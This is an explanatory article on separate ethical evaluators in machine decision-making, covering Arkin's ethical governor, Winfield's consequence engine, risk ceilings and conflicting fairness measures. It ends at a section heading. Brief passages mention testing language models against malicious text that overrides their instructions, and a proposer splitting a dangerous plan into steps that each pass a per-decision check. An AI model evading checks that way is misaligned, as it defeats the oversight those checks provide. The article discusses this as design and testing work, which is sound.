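# Separate ethical evaluators in AI decision-making

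## What a separate ethical evaluator is

A separate ethical evaluator is a part of an AI system that judges a proposed action from one ethical standpoint, such as preventing harm or being fair to the people concerned. Another component, the proposer, suggests the action, and one or more evaluators give their verdicts before the system acts. Researchers began designing these systems for robots in the 2000s and now build them from language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

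The idea belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into how machines decide. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish this concern with machines' own actions from computer ethics, which examines how people use computers. Ordinary product safety covers faults such as a toaster catching fire, but an autonomous system can do harm while every part of it works as intended. Colin Allen gives an example from a drive he made from Texas almost to the Pacific. He had not used a particular credit card on the trip, and when he tried to buy fuel with it, the company's central computer flagged his account as suspicious. A human agent heard his story and removed the flag. Only a tank of fuel was at stake, but Allen, Wallach and Smit ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

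They also doubt that engineers can foresee such cases one by one. Hundreds of people in different companies work on the components of a modern machine, and possibly nobody understands how the whole machine will respond to new inputs. So the machine needs a way to assess its own options. They call this "ethical subroutines", a phrase borrowed from *Star Trek*, but they are wary of it because using it assumes that lines of code can capture ethical knowledge.

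### Safe by design, or explicit about ethics

A machine can behave acceptably without representing anything ethical. The usual way to mark the difference is philosopher James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security considerations built into their design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance before it pays out, and a cockpit device sounds a warning when the ground is close. Neither contains any representation of theft or death. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also make such judgements, and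 have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).

Moor wanted to develop explicit agents, which he describes as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. He thought full agents were too ambitious a goal, at least for the time being, and implicit agents too modest. In a hospital, a bedside monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's pulse drops is an implicit agent. A program that allocates beds and keeps a running estimate of the harm to patients it turns away might count as an explicit one.

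Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between them may sometimes be one of degree, and that one machine can be of several kinds at once. He also counted a machine as explicit if it has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. That clause matters for evaluators made from language models, because such a model may apply and cite the principle that like cases deserve like treatment even if an engineer can't find where the model stores it.

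Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, object that Moor never defines an agent, which leaves it unclear whether an autopilot is one, and that the levels in his typology don't help distinguish technical designs. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the four levels are still useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act. The survey's second objection matters most here, because a program that weighs benefit, risk and fairness in a single formula can be just as explicit as one with a separate evaluator for each. Using separate evaluators is a further choice about where in the machine the judging happens.

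### Where the ethics comes from

Designers also have to decide how to put ethical content into the machine. Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches in *Artificial Morality* (2005), and Wallach and Allen developed the distinction in *Moral Machines*. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) still found it often in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, their review of 172 articles on aligning AI with human values.

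In a top-down design, people write a rule, a standard or a moral theory into the system, which makes its behaviour fairly predictable. But as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, people rarely state their ethical knowledge in enough detail for a machine, so somebody has to interpret it first and may lose or distort part of it. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach treats Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a warning. The laws require a robot to avoid harming humans, to obey them and to preserve itself, in that order of priority, but they don't settle what the robot should do when two people give it contradictory orders.

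A bottom-up design learns from experience, for instance from examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, or from rewards for good conduct. Nobody has to spell out a theory, but the machine may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those it learned from. A hybrid design combines hand-written rules with learning. For example, a hospital might write the rule that patients with equal need get equal treatment, and use a learned model to estimate need.

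Designers make this choice separately for each evaluator. The harm evaluator could be a model trained on past patients' outcomes while the fairness evaluator applies a written policy, and the two would then fail in different ways. Designers who write rules must also decide how binding each rule is. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. Ethicists similarly distinguish absolute duties from prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. In a system with several evaluators, a hard constraint naturally becomes a veto, which lets one evaluator block an action regardless of the others' results, and a soft constraint becomes a score.

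### Three families of ethical theory

Most top-down designs draw on one of three families of theory.

Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, usually measured by well-being. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, adds up the well-being of everyone the action affects.

In deontology, an action is right if it conforms to moral rules or duties, including the duty to respect other people's rights. A lie can therefore be wrong even if it leaves everyone better off.

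In virtue ethics, a person's character matters more than any single act. A good action is one that shows virtues such as courage or benevolence.

Tolmeijer and colleagues apply all three theories to one example, in which some teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway and a woman comes to his aid. The consequentialist approves of her action because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, the deontologist because there is a duty to help people in distress, and the virtue ethicist because she showed benevolence and courage. Three evaluators built on these theories would return the same verdict here, but an observer could infer little from that about the next case, where their different reasons may lead to different verdicts.

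Evaluators based on different theories also need different information. A consequentialist evaluator needs a forecast of what each option will lead to. A deontological one needs a description of the act and a list of rules, and some versions of the theory require more than that. Suppose John means to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth. A Kantian would condemn him for his intention, but an evaluator that sees only the proposed message would approve it as true and helpful. A virtue ethics evaluator is even harder to build because no single action establishes a character, and the survey found that researchers have seldom used this theory.

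Some designers combine ethical theories in one machine, hoping that one theory will make up for the weaknesses of another. The survey calls these machines hybrids too, though it also uses the word in a different sense, for machines that mix rules and learning. Combining theories can create conflicts that a single theory would not have had, and the machine then needs a way to resolve them.

### The parts of the system

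A system with separate evaluators has four kinds of components. The proposer suggests an action or an answer before any ethical check. It might be a robot's route planner, a scheduling program or a language model. Each evaluator returns a verdict on the suggestion, which can be a permission, a ranking of several options, a score or a written argument. An aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one decision. The gate then allows, changes or blocks the action, or refers it to a person.

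Small systems can omit some of these parts. A system with a single evaluator has nothing to aggregate. One example is the ethical governor, an early design that checks a military robot's use of lethal force. A system with evaluators but no gate only gives advice.

In practice, an evaluator can be considered separate if an engineer can give it a proposed action and get its verdict without running the rest of the system. A planner that subtracts points for expected injuries in the middle of its own calculation fails this test, even if its ethics are explicit. Two evaluators that pass this test may be different programs written by different teams, or they may be one language model called twice, once with instructions to look for harm and once with instructions to look for unfairness. In the second case, the evaluators have separate roles but share the model's blind spots.

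### One bed, three options

Suppose a hospital uses a program to help allocate beds. One monitored bed is free, with equipment that tracks a patient's vital signs and alerts the staff, and more patients are eligible than the bed can take. The proposer puts forward three options:

- (A) give the bed to the patient with the highest expected benefit;
- (B) hold a lottery among the eligible patients;
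- (C) hold the bed and refer the choice to a clinician.

Three evaluators assess the options. The harm evaluator assesses what injury or suffering each option is likely to cause, including to patients who do not get the bed. The safety evaluator checks what could go wrong in carrying out the option, such as an out-of-date record behind the benefit estimate or a patient who deteriorates unobserved while the bed is empty. The fairness evaluator checks whether patients with equal claims get an equal chance, and whether the benefit estimate disadvantages any group.

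Option C does not automatically solve the problem. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a decision not to act has a moral side too, and here the patients wait while the clinician decides. Allen and colleagues ask whether a machine that hands over to people whenever every option might hurt someone is autonomous enough to be useful. Moor separates the question of whether a machine is competent to decide from the question of whether people should let it. A robot might be able to choose a woman's next meal well, and she might still be right to want to choose for herself. Yet he also thought that after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, where the human relief effort failed badly, a machine might do triage more competently and more fairly than people. So C has to be justified against A and B. It also differs from the gate's power to refer a case, which the gate can use after the verdicts are in,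 whatever the proposer put forward.

### Three ways of dividing the work

Each of the hospital's evaluators assesses the same options for a different concern, and none is meant to give the whole moral answer. Their disagreements are usually about trade-offs, such as how much expected benefit the hospital should give up for equal chances. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any evaluator is wrong.

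A division by ethical theory would put a consequentialist, a deontological and perhaps a virtue-based evaluator in front of the same three options. Each theory is meant to give the whole answer, so the evaluators could agree on every fact about the patients and still disagree about what makes an allocation right. One way to handle this is to treat the theories as voters. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) reports a tutorial in Manchester in November 2026 where the economist Marcus Pivato presented that proposal, along with the notion of choiceworthiness, which is how much reason there is to choose an action according to a given moral theory. Scallan wondered whether the points on which theories converge might bring us nearer to moral truth, but she reports that Pivato was not sympathetic to the idea.

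Designers can also divide the work among evaluators that each represent a group of stakeholders. In the hospital, these groups might be waiting patients, ward nurses and the managers responsible for the budget. Disagreement between evaluators is then a conflict of interests, and designers also have to decide who gets an evaluator. For example, a patient who will arrive by ambulance in an hour has a stake in who gets the bed, but no evaluator represents that patient.

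Real designs mix these divisions, which can cause problems. For example, a design with both a utilitarian evaluator and a harm evaluator counts expected suffering twice, because the utilitarian evaluator already includes it.

### Why separate at all

One argument for separation is that it provides a second opinion. If the proposer overlooks a patient who will deteriorate without monitoring, the harm evaluator may catch the omission. How useful this is depends on whether the two make mistakes on different cases. If both rely on the same faulty record, the check adds nothing. Counting how often they fail on the same cases measures this overlap.

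Designers also say that separation makes disagreement visible. A single formula hides a conflict between benefit and fairness by combining them into one total, whereas separate verdicts leave a record that a clinician or a patient's family can look at. The record is useful only if the evaluators are labeled accurately. A "fairness evaluator" may actually be reacting to the length of a patient's file. Testers can check by changing only the features relevant to fairness and seeing whether the verdict changes.

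Separate evaluators may also make a system easier to maintain. A hospital that revises its allocation policy could replace the fairness evaluator, audit the new one by itself and leave the rest alone. This benefit is plausible for the evaluator itself but much less certain for the whole system, since Allen and colleagues warn that modular design can leave nobody with a full understanding of how the modules interact. For example, a new fairness evaluator with a wider range of scores could outweigh the harm evaluator even if nobody had changed the harm evaluator.

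Wallach doubts the whole approach. Discussing future machines that might try to override their restraints, he suggests that moral propensities should be built into the foundations of a complex system rather than added on. His point also applies to much simpler machines, because an evaluator can judge only the options the proposer gives it. For example, a hospital with one free monitored bed might be able to free a second by safely moving a stable patient out. A proposer that doesn't take account of the people waiting may never suggest the move, and then even a good evaluator can't approve it.

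## Checking an action before it is carried out

The ethical governor is the kind of add-on that Wallach distrusted. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented it in 2009 as a check on armed robots. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it can stop an attack before a weapon leaves the aircraft. In a later account of the work, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner call it a "bolt-on component". The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

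The governor checks only the use of lethal force. It lets a command to turn left through, but if the controller issues a command to fire a missile, the governor must either confirm that the attack is permissible or replace it with a permissible action, which may mean doing nothing. Alan Winfield's consequence engine, built in Bristol five years later, does a similar job using simulation instead of written rules.

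### The governor's rules

The laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, apply to every mission. Rules of engagement are instructions about when force is allowed on a particular mission. Programmers write each rule from either source as a constraint, which is a record with a fixed set of fields. The record that protects cultural landmarks looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
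| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field, the classification, groups constraints by type, such as discrimination or proportionality, so that the program can go through them in order. The two descriptions let the system explain a verdict to an operator, including through a companion component called the responsibility advisor, but are not used in the calculation.

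Constraints from the laws of war are kept in a long-term store, and changing one requires special "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement go into a short-term store for the mission. Each constraint has an "active" field that an operator can use to switch it off. This makes it convenient to adapt the rules to a mission, but it is also a weak point, because a constraint that is switched off has no effect on the verdict, however important the law behind it.

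### From sensor data to a verdict

Before the formula in the last row of the table can be applied, the evidence generator must establish whether its two parts are true. It takes in sensor data, the proposed action and mission data such as the boundaries of the zones where the robot may attack. From these it produces logical assertions, for example that the target is inside the zone or close to a hospital. "Discriminated" means that the perception system has classified the target, for example as a "combatant", with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission. The governor rebuilds all the assertions each time it receives a new action to check.

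It then runs its tests in a fixed order:

1. Has the perception system discriminated the target with enough certainty?
2. Are all the active prohibitions false?
3. Is at least one active obligation true, such as an order to engage enemy convoys?
4. Is there a way to attack that keeps the damage proportionate?

The robot fires only if every answer is yes, so a single prohibition blocks the attack. A single obligation is enough to pass the third test, but without one the robot does not fire, even if no rule forbids the attack. The governor is stricter than the law in this respect, because the law often permits soldiers to shoot when they are not required to.

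The second test has a gap, however. If a cemetery is missing from the robot's map, the evidence generator produces no assertion that the target is near a landmark, so the formula does not evaluate to true and the prohibition does not stop the attack. As the algorithm is written, a missing assertion has the same effect as evidence that no landmark is there. By contrast, missing information about an obligation makes the robot more cautious.

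The fourth test weighs the damage to civilians against the military value of the target. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries one release position after another, discarding any from which the blast would violate a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates "carnage," the designers' term for structural damage and casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high, it repeats the search with less effective weapons until it finds an acceptable combination of weapon and position or runs out of weapons.

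A table sets the limit on collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. The robot may cause no collateral damage at a rating of 1, low damage at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The designers made up these limits and the figures for the weapons for the demonstration. Against a small convoy, for instance, the chain gun has a 2% chance of success and endangers noncombatants within one foot, while a 500-pound bomb has a 90% chance and endangers them within 2,000 feet. The design combines deontological prohibitions, which no military benefit can outweigh, with a consequentialist estimate of carnage, which is used only to choose among attacks that the prohibitions allow.

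When an attack fails a test, the governor sends a suppression message to the component that controls the weapons, and the robot continues its mission. The governor also reports the constraint responsible to the planning software, so that the software or a human commander can find another course of action. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies it as a noncombatant and signals friendly forces to take the target prisoner.

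### A cemetery and a convoy

Arkin's group tested a prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. They set the controller of a simulated drone to attack every enemy unit it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside an attack zone. The controller orders an attack. Both parts of the landmark formula are true, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stands close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. An obligation to engage convoys applies, and the program finds a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill someone in the taxi. The governor permits this attack, which complies with every rule in the system. That compliance does not settle whether the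 rules should allow an attack that risks a death in the taxi.

These runs show that the program can follow its rules when its facts are right, but they don't test whether it would get the facts right, because the scenarios supply them. The designers acknowledged this, calling accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research" (quoted in Dennis and Fisher, 2018, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*). Arkin and colleagues later conceded that such accuracy was beyond the state of the art in most situations, although they expected machines to surpass people eventually.

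If the perception system wrongly labels a wedding party as combatants with high certainty, every later test starts from a false premise. The governor could then approve the attack and produce a complete record of its reasons, all of them valid except for the mistake about who the people were.

Arkin's group built a safeguard for wrong predictions. After each attack, a companion program called the ethical adaptor compares the actual damage with the governor's estimate. If the damage is significantly worse than predicted, the adaptor raises a number that the designers call guilt. As the number passes certain thresholds, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. The number cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it. In one simulated scenario, the robot drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian deaths, and two noncombatants die. The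 adaptor acts only after an attack, so it could not have prevented those deaths, though it may make the next such mistake less deadly.

### Simulating what happens next

A drone that checks its attacks against a list of prohibitions can always comply by not attacking. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) consider a situation where doing nothing can lead to harm. A robot and a person are both heading towards a hole in the ground, and the robot has four possible next actions. The robot's consequence engine simulates the outcome of each action and scores the danger to the robot and to the person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

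| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine keeps the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it keeps those least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores differ between actions, so the engine selects "ahead right", which makes the robot bump into the human before she reaches the hole. A robot that protected only itself would have turned left or stood still. The rule resembles Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, but Winfield and colleagues do not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical.

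The engine runs alongside the robot's controller and influences its choice of action. According to Winfield's description on the website Robohub, it does this only by ruling actions out.

His team tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A had a consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 centimetres across. A could save H only by moving into its path, so that H's collision avoidance would turn it aside.

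The engine needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in the half second allowed for each round, the engine could simulate about 300 seconds. This was enough to compare about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each. In each action, A would drive to a different point on a six-by-five grid.

With that many options, the team replaced the if-then rule with a score for each action. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the score as a weighted sum of how close the action took A to its goal, how close it took A to the "humans" and whether it put A or one of them in danger. The system selected the action with the highest score. The team chose weights that let danger to a human outweigh progress towards the goal, so the priority stated explicitly in the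 original rule now depended on the weights.

### One human, then two

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its course, turned H aside and then went on to its goal. This also worked every time, although Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs.

They then added H2, a second stand-in for a human, at the same distance from the hole as H, and carried out 33 runs. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, reports that A rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. A therefore rescued at least one in 58% of the runs.

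When A failed to save either robot, Winfield says, there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, then turning towards the other and arriving too late for both. Winfield called this dithering, but when a reader objected that the robot had no mind to make up, he agreed that he had used "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence".

Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, attributes this to the engine running continuously, which lets A's decision change every half second. The engine doesn't store its previous choice, and because H and H2 are in almost equal danger, the scores for going to either are almost equal too. A small change in position can then reverse the ranking, and A loses time with each reversal. The successful runs depended on luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same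 moment, so sometimes the engine detected danger to H or H2 first, and A set off before the other also needed rescuing.

Each half-second choice was defensible by the engine's own scores, but together the choices left nobody rescued when there was time to rescue one. It is hard to think of a moral theory that recommends this. An evaluator that judges actions one at a time can miss this kind of failure.

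Starting afresh also let A correct its forecast as it got closer. The engine models H as continuing in a straight line at its current speed, which is never quite true. If A had to stick to its first choice, it would stop dithering, but it might also persist with a rescue that it would have abandoned given a better forecast. The team deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine its content. A reader of Winfield's blog noted that Asimov had already considered the problem in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. In this experiment, sticking to a choice would probably have mattered more than how A made it.

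The 58% figure is a poor guide to how a robot would perform elsewhere, because the team made the test as balanced as possible. In an unequal emergency, the engine's ranking would be clearer and it would be less likely to switch.

### What the evaluators need to know

The governor mainly has to classify things, such as whether a person is a combatant or a building is a hospital, while the consequence engine mainly has to predict what will happen next. But the governor also has to predict blast damage, and the engine needs the hole's location. Winfield's team dealt with perception much as Arkin's did, by supplying the information directly. A motion-tracking system gave A the other robots' positions and directions, and the experimenters gave it the location of the hole. They also programmed its model of the surroundings in advance, so A could not have responded to a new obstacle or a second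 hole.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) class Arkin's work as simulation and count Winfield's experiments among the very few with real robots. Using physical robots affected the results, because their small variations determined which rescues succeeded. Neither set of tests offers much evidence about perception, however. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were in use in the real world, so there is no operational record to provide that evidence either.

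The consequences of failure also differ. If the governor wrongly blocks an attack, the drone flies on and the military loses an opportunity, so doing nothing is a sensible default for a weapon. It would be a terrible default for A, because the human would fall into the hole. The hospital program that allocates beds is closer to A than to the drone in this respect.

The engine's speed limits how many actions it can check and how far ahead it can look. With 300 seconds of simulated time per round, it can look 10 seconds ahead for 30 actions or 5 seconds ahead for 60. The governor applies its logical tests to one proposed attack at a time, but its search for a proportionate attack grows with the number of weapons and release positions. Dennis and Fisher point out that the time available depends on the job. They describe a later governor from Arkin's group that monitors conversations between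 people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stop a patient's face from showing emotion, which strains the relationship. This governor detects cues such as raised voices and intervenes with a remark or a gesture, and it has more time to do so than a robot that must prevent an accident.

Simulation also limits the kinds of harm an evaluator can detect. Dennis and Fisher note that a simulator can predict a collision but cannot establish a risk to someone's autonomy, and they doubt it could handle privacy within a family. A system that must consider all of these would need several methods of gathering evidence, and they found that researchers had barely explored how to do this.

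Even with perfect information, an evaluator cannot choose a rescue that isn't available. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine on a five-by-five grid so they could use formal verification, which proves properties of a program. In some positions, the hole lay between the robot and the human, and no move could save the human in time. Sometimes a good option exists but the controller doesn't offer it. A later consequence engine, on humanoid Nao robots, examined only a limited set of options. Dennis and Fisher observe that the controller generating those options was therefore already using ethical considerations, at least implicitly. The Bristol researchers were working on a version in which the ethical component could request more options if the first were not good enough.

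### Can rules replace judgement?

The main objection to the governor is that applying the laws of war requires judgement that cannot be written as rules. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report produced with a Harvard law clinic, calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. When it announced the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that such weapons could not adequately distinguish soldiers from civilians or apply the human judgement needed to decide whether civilian harm outweighs military advantage.

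Distinguishing soldiers from civilians is partly a problem of perception, so better sensors might help. Proportionality is harder, because no sensor measures whether a military advantage is worth a civilian death. The governor's table allows medium damage for a target rated 3 but not for one rated 2, but somebody must still decide what counts as medium and how to rate a particular bridge on a given day. If people decide beforehand, they can't see the situation, and if the program decides, it would need the judgement that the table was meant to replace. In a later statement, Human Rights Watch argues more generally that nobody could program or train such systems in advance for every situation.

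The design partly addresses this because the governor permits an attack only when there is an obligation to attack, so it will often hold fire in an unfamiliar situation. That doesn't help when an unfamiliar situation looks like a familiar one, such as a convoy of military trucks carrying refugees.

Arkin replies that the robot doesn't have to be perfect, only better than human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that a robot could hold fire when uncertain because it has no need to protect itself, and that it would not act out of anger or fear. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources before firing. It also need not distort new information to fit its expectations, a human tendency that he says may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also monitor the soldiers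 around it and report their violations.

He supports this with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that human judgement in war is reliable, but much weaker evidence for the governor. A machine without anger or a desire for revenge might well commit fewer deliberate abuses. But the survey findings that Arkin cites do not show how often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants or misjudge proportionality, and the governor's simulations provide no error rate to compare with theirs. Arkin's own list of "daunting problems" includes translating the law into a form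 that machines can use and telling combatants from noncombatants. His case therefore depends on solving problems that his critics consider insoluble. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, 2013) accordingly draws the modest conclusion that a ban would be premature.

Legal scholars still disagree about whether machines could comply with the rules of war. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the claim that they never will because they lack human understanding and compassion. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and define autonomous weapons too broadly. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people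 do. If they are right, Arkin's comparison with human soldiers cannot settle whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, because even a governor that applied every rule correctly would not meet their objection.

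## Evaluators for harm, safety and fairness

The governor and the consequence engine each contain a single evaluator. The hospital program that allocates beds has three. One adds up expected damage, another checks the chance of a particular disaster, and the third compares groups of patients. Because they calculate different quantities, they can return conflicting verdicts even when each works correctly and all use the same forecasts.

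### Expected harm and a ceiling on risk

A harm evaluator lists the bad outcomes an action could have, multiplies the probability of each by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected harm = sum of (probability × severity)

A safety evaluator looks only at one grave kind of event, such as a death, and applies a limit:

Permit the action only if probability of the event ≤ ceiling

Suppose the program has to choose between two options:

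| Option | Possible outcome | Probability | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A loss | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Y | A death | 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 |

The harm evaluator ranks Y above X. A safety evaluator that caps the risk of death at 0.01% permits X but rejects Y because Y's risk is ten times the limit.

Neither evaluator has made a mistake. Over 1,000 such decisions, X would cause about 100 losses and Y about one death. On this severity scale a death is as bad as 50 losses, so Y does less harm in total. The safety evaluator does not weigh deaths against losses, so it would reject Y even if the loss from X were certain.

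One advantage of ignoring severity is that the safety verdict does not depend on the figure of 500, which somebody had to choose. The harm evaluator would have ranked X first if that figure had been above 1,000, or if the true chance of death were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, and people find it hard to estimate such small probabilities. The safety verdict is the same in all these cases. But applying the ceiling also requires a difficult estimate. Someone relying on observation alone would need about 30,000 trials without a death to be 95% confident that a risk is below 0.01%.

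A ceiling on each decision also does not limit the total risk. A program that makes a million decisions, each at the ceiling, will cause about 100 deaths without breaking the rule. A proposer could get a dangerous plan approved by dividing it into ten steps that each pass. Designers can prevent this by limiting the total risk over a plan or a month.

If seriously ill patients are waiting at the hospital, every option may leave somebody with more than a 0.01% chance of dying, including referring the choice to a clinician. An absolute ceiling at that level would then reject every option. The safety evaluator needs a baseline, such as the risk patients would face under the hospital's usual procedure, to limit the risk the program adds. Choosing the baseline is also an ethical decision, since a hospital with poor procedures would have a baseline that is easy to meet.

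Designers also use ceilings for less serious events. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes gates that can stop a language model's release. In one example, testers try to override the model's instructions with malicious text. If more than 1% of attempts succeed, the developers strengthen the safeguards and delay the release. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it but reports no results.

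### Three measures of fairness

Neither formula accounts for who bears the risk. X's expected harm would still be 1 if all the losses fell on patients from one district. Fairness evaluators examine how risk is distributed, but researchers disagree about what they should compare.

Suppose the hospital's program flags patients who it predicts will deteriorate without monitoring. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several measures that could apply to such a program, including these:

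- **Demographic parity:** the program flags the same proportion of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** both groups have the same false positive rate (the share of patients flagged among those who would not deteriorate) and the same false negative rate (the share left unflagged among those who would).
- **Equal predictive value:** a flag is equally reliable in both groups, so the same share of flagged patients would in fact deteriorate.

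An evaluator can check demographic parity from the program's decisions alone. The other two measures require knowing who would have deteriorated without intervention. The hospital often can't find this out, because flagged patients get a monitored bed and prompt treatment.

All three measures are calculated over many decisions. A single decision, such as giving one bed to one patient, has no error rate, so a fairness evaluator has to assess the general policy or keep a running record. Catapang's fairness gate, for instance, flags a system when the difference between two groups' rates exceeds 0.1. His example is a chatbot that recommends refunds to 65% of customers in one group and 55% in another, a gap exactly at the limit. A gap that size would often arise by chance with 20 customers in each group, but almost never with 2,000. Catapang therefore asks for confidence intervals alongside the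 measures.

### Why the measures conflict

Much of the research on these measures began with a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims held.

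She showed that the two findings are connected. If p is the base rate (the share of a group who reoffend, or in the hospital, who would deteriorate), PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Counting people shows why. The program correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly flagged by the share that should not be flagged, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

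Suppose the hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, and in both groups the predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2. The groups differ only in their base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would not deteriorate | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
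| Flagged in total | 50% | 20% |

Among patients who don't need monitoring, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The program also fails demographic parity.

A designer can shift this inequality to another measure but cannot remove it. Suppose she lowers group A's false positive rate to 5% and keeps the predictive value at 0.8. The program can then flag only 125 patients in group A, 100 of them correctly, and it misses 400 of the 500 who would deteriorate. Suppose instead she finds a better predictor for group A, which wrongly flags only 25 patients and still catches 400. The error rates then match between the groups, but a flag is right 94% of the time in group A and 80% in group B.

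The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if flags are never wrong. Neither was true of COMPAS. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. These rates may not reflect actual reoffending, because they depend on whom the police rearrested.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. One of them, Manish Raghavan, explains in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024) that the result is mathematical and applies to human decision-makers too, so the hospital can't avoid the conflict by replacing the program with a clinician. Referring only some cases to a clinician doesn't help either. A program could pick out patients among whom the two groups have equal base rates, satisfy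 every measure for them and refer everyone else, but the whole process, including the clinician's decisions, would still face the conflict.

If the hospital had a separate fairness evaluator for each measure, the evaluators would therefore disagree as long as the base rates differed and some flags were wrong. If the program needed approval from all of them, it would never run.

### Choosing a measure or changing the decision

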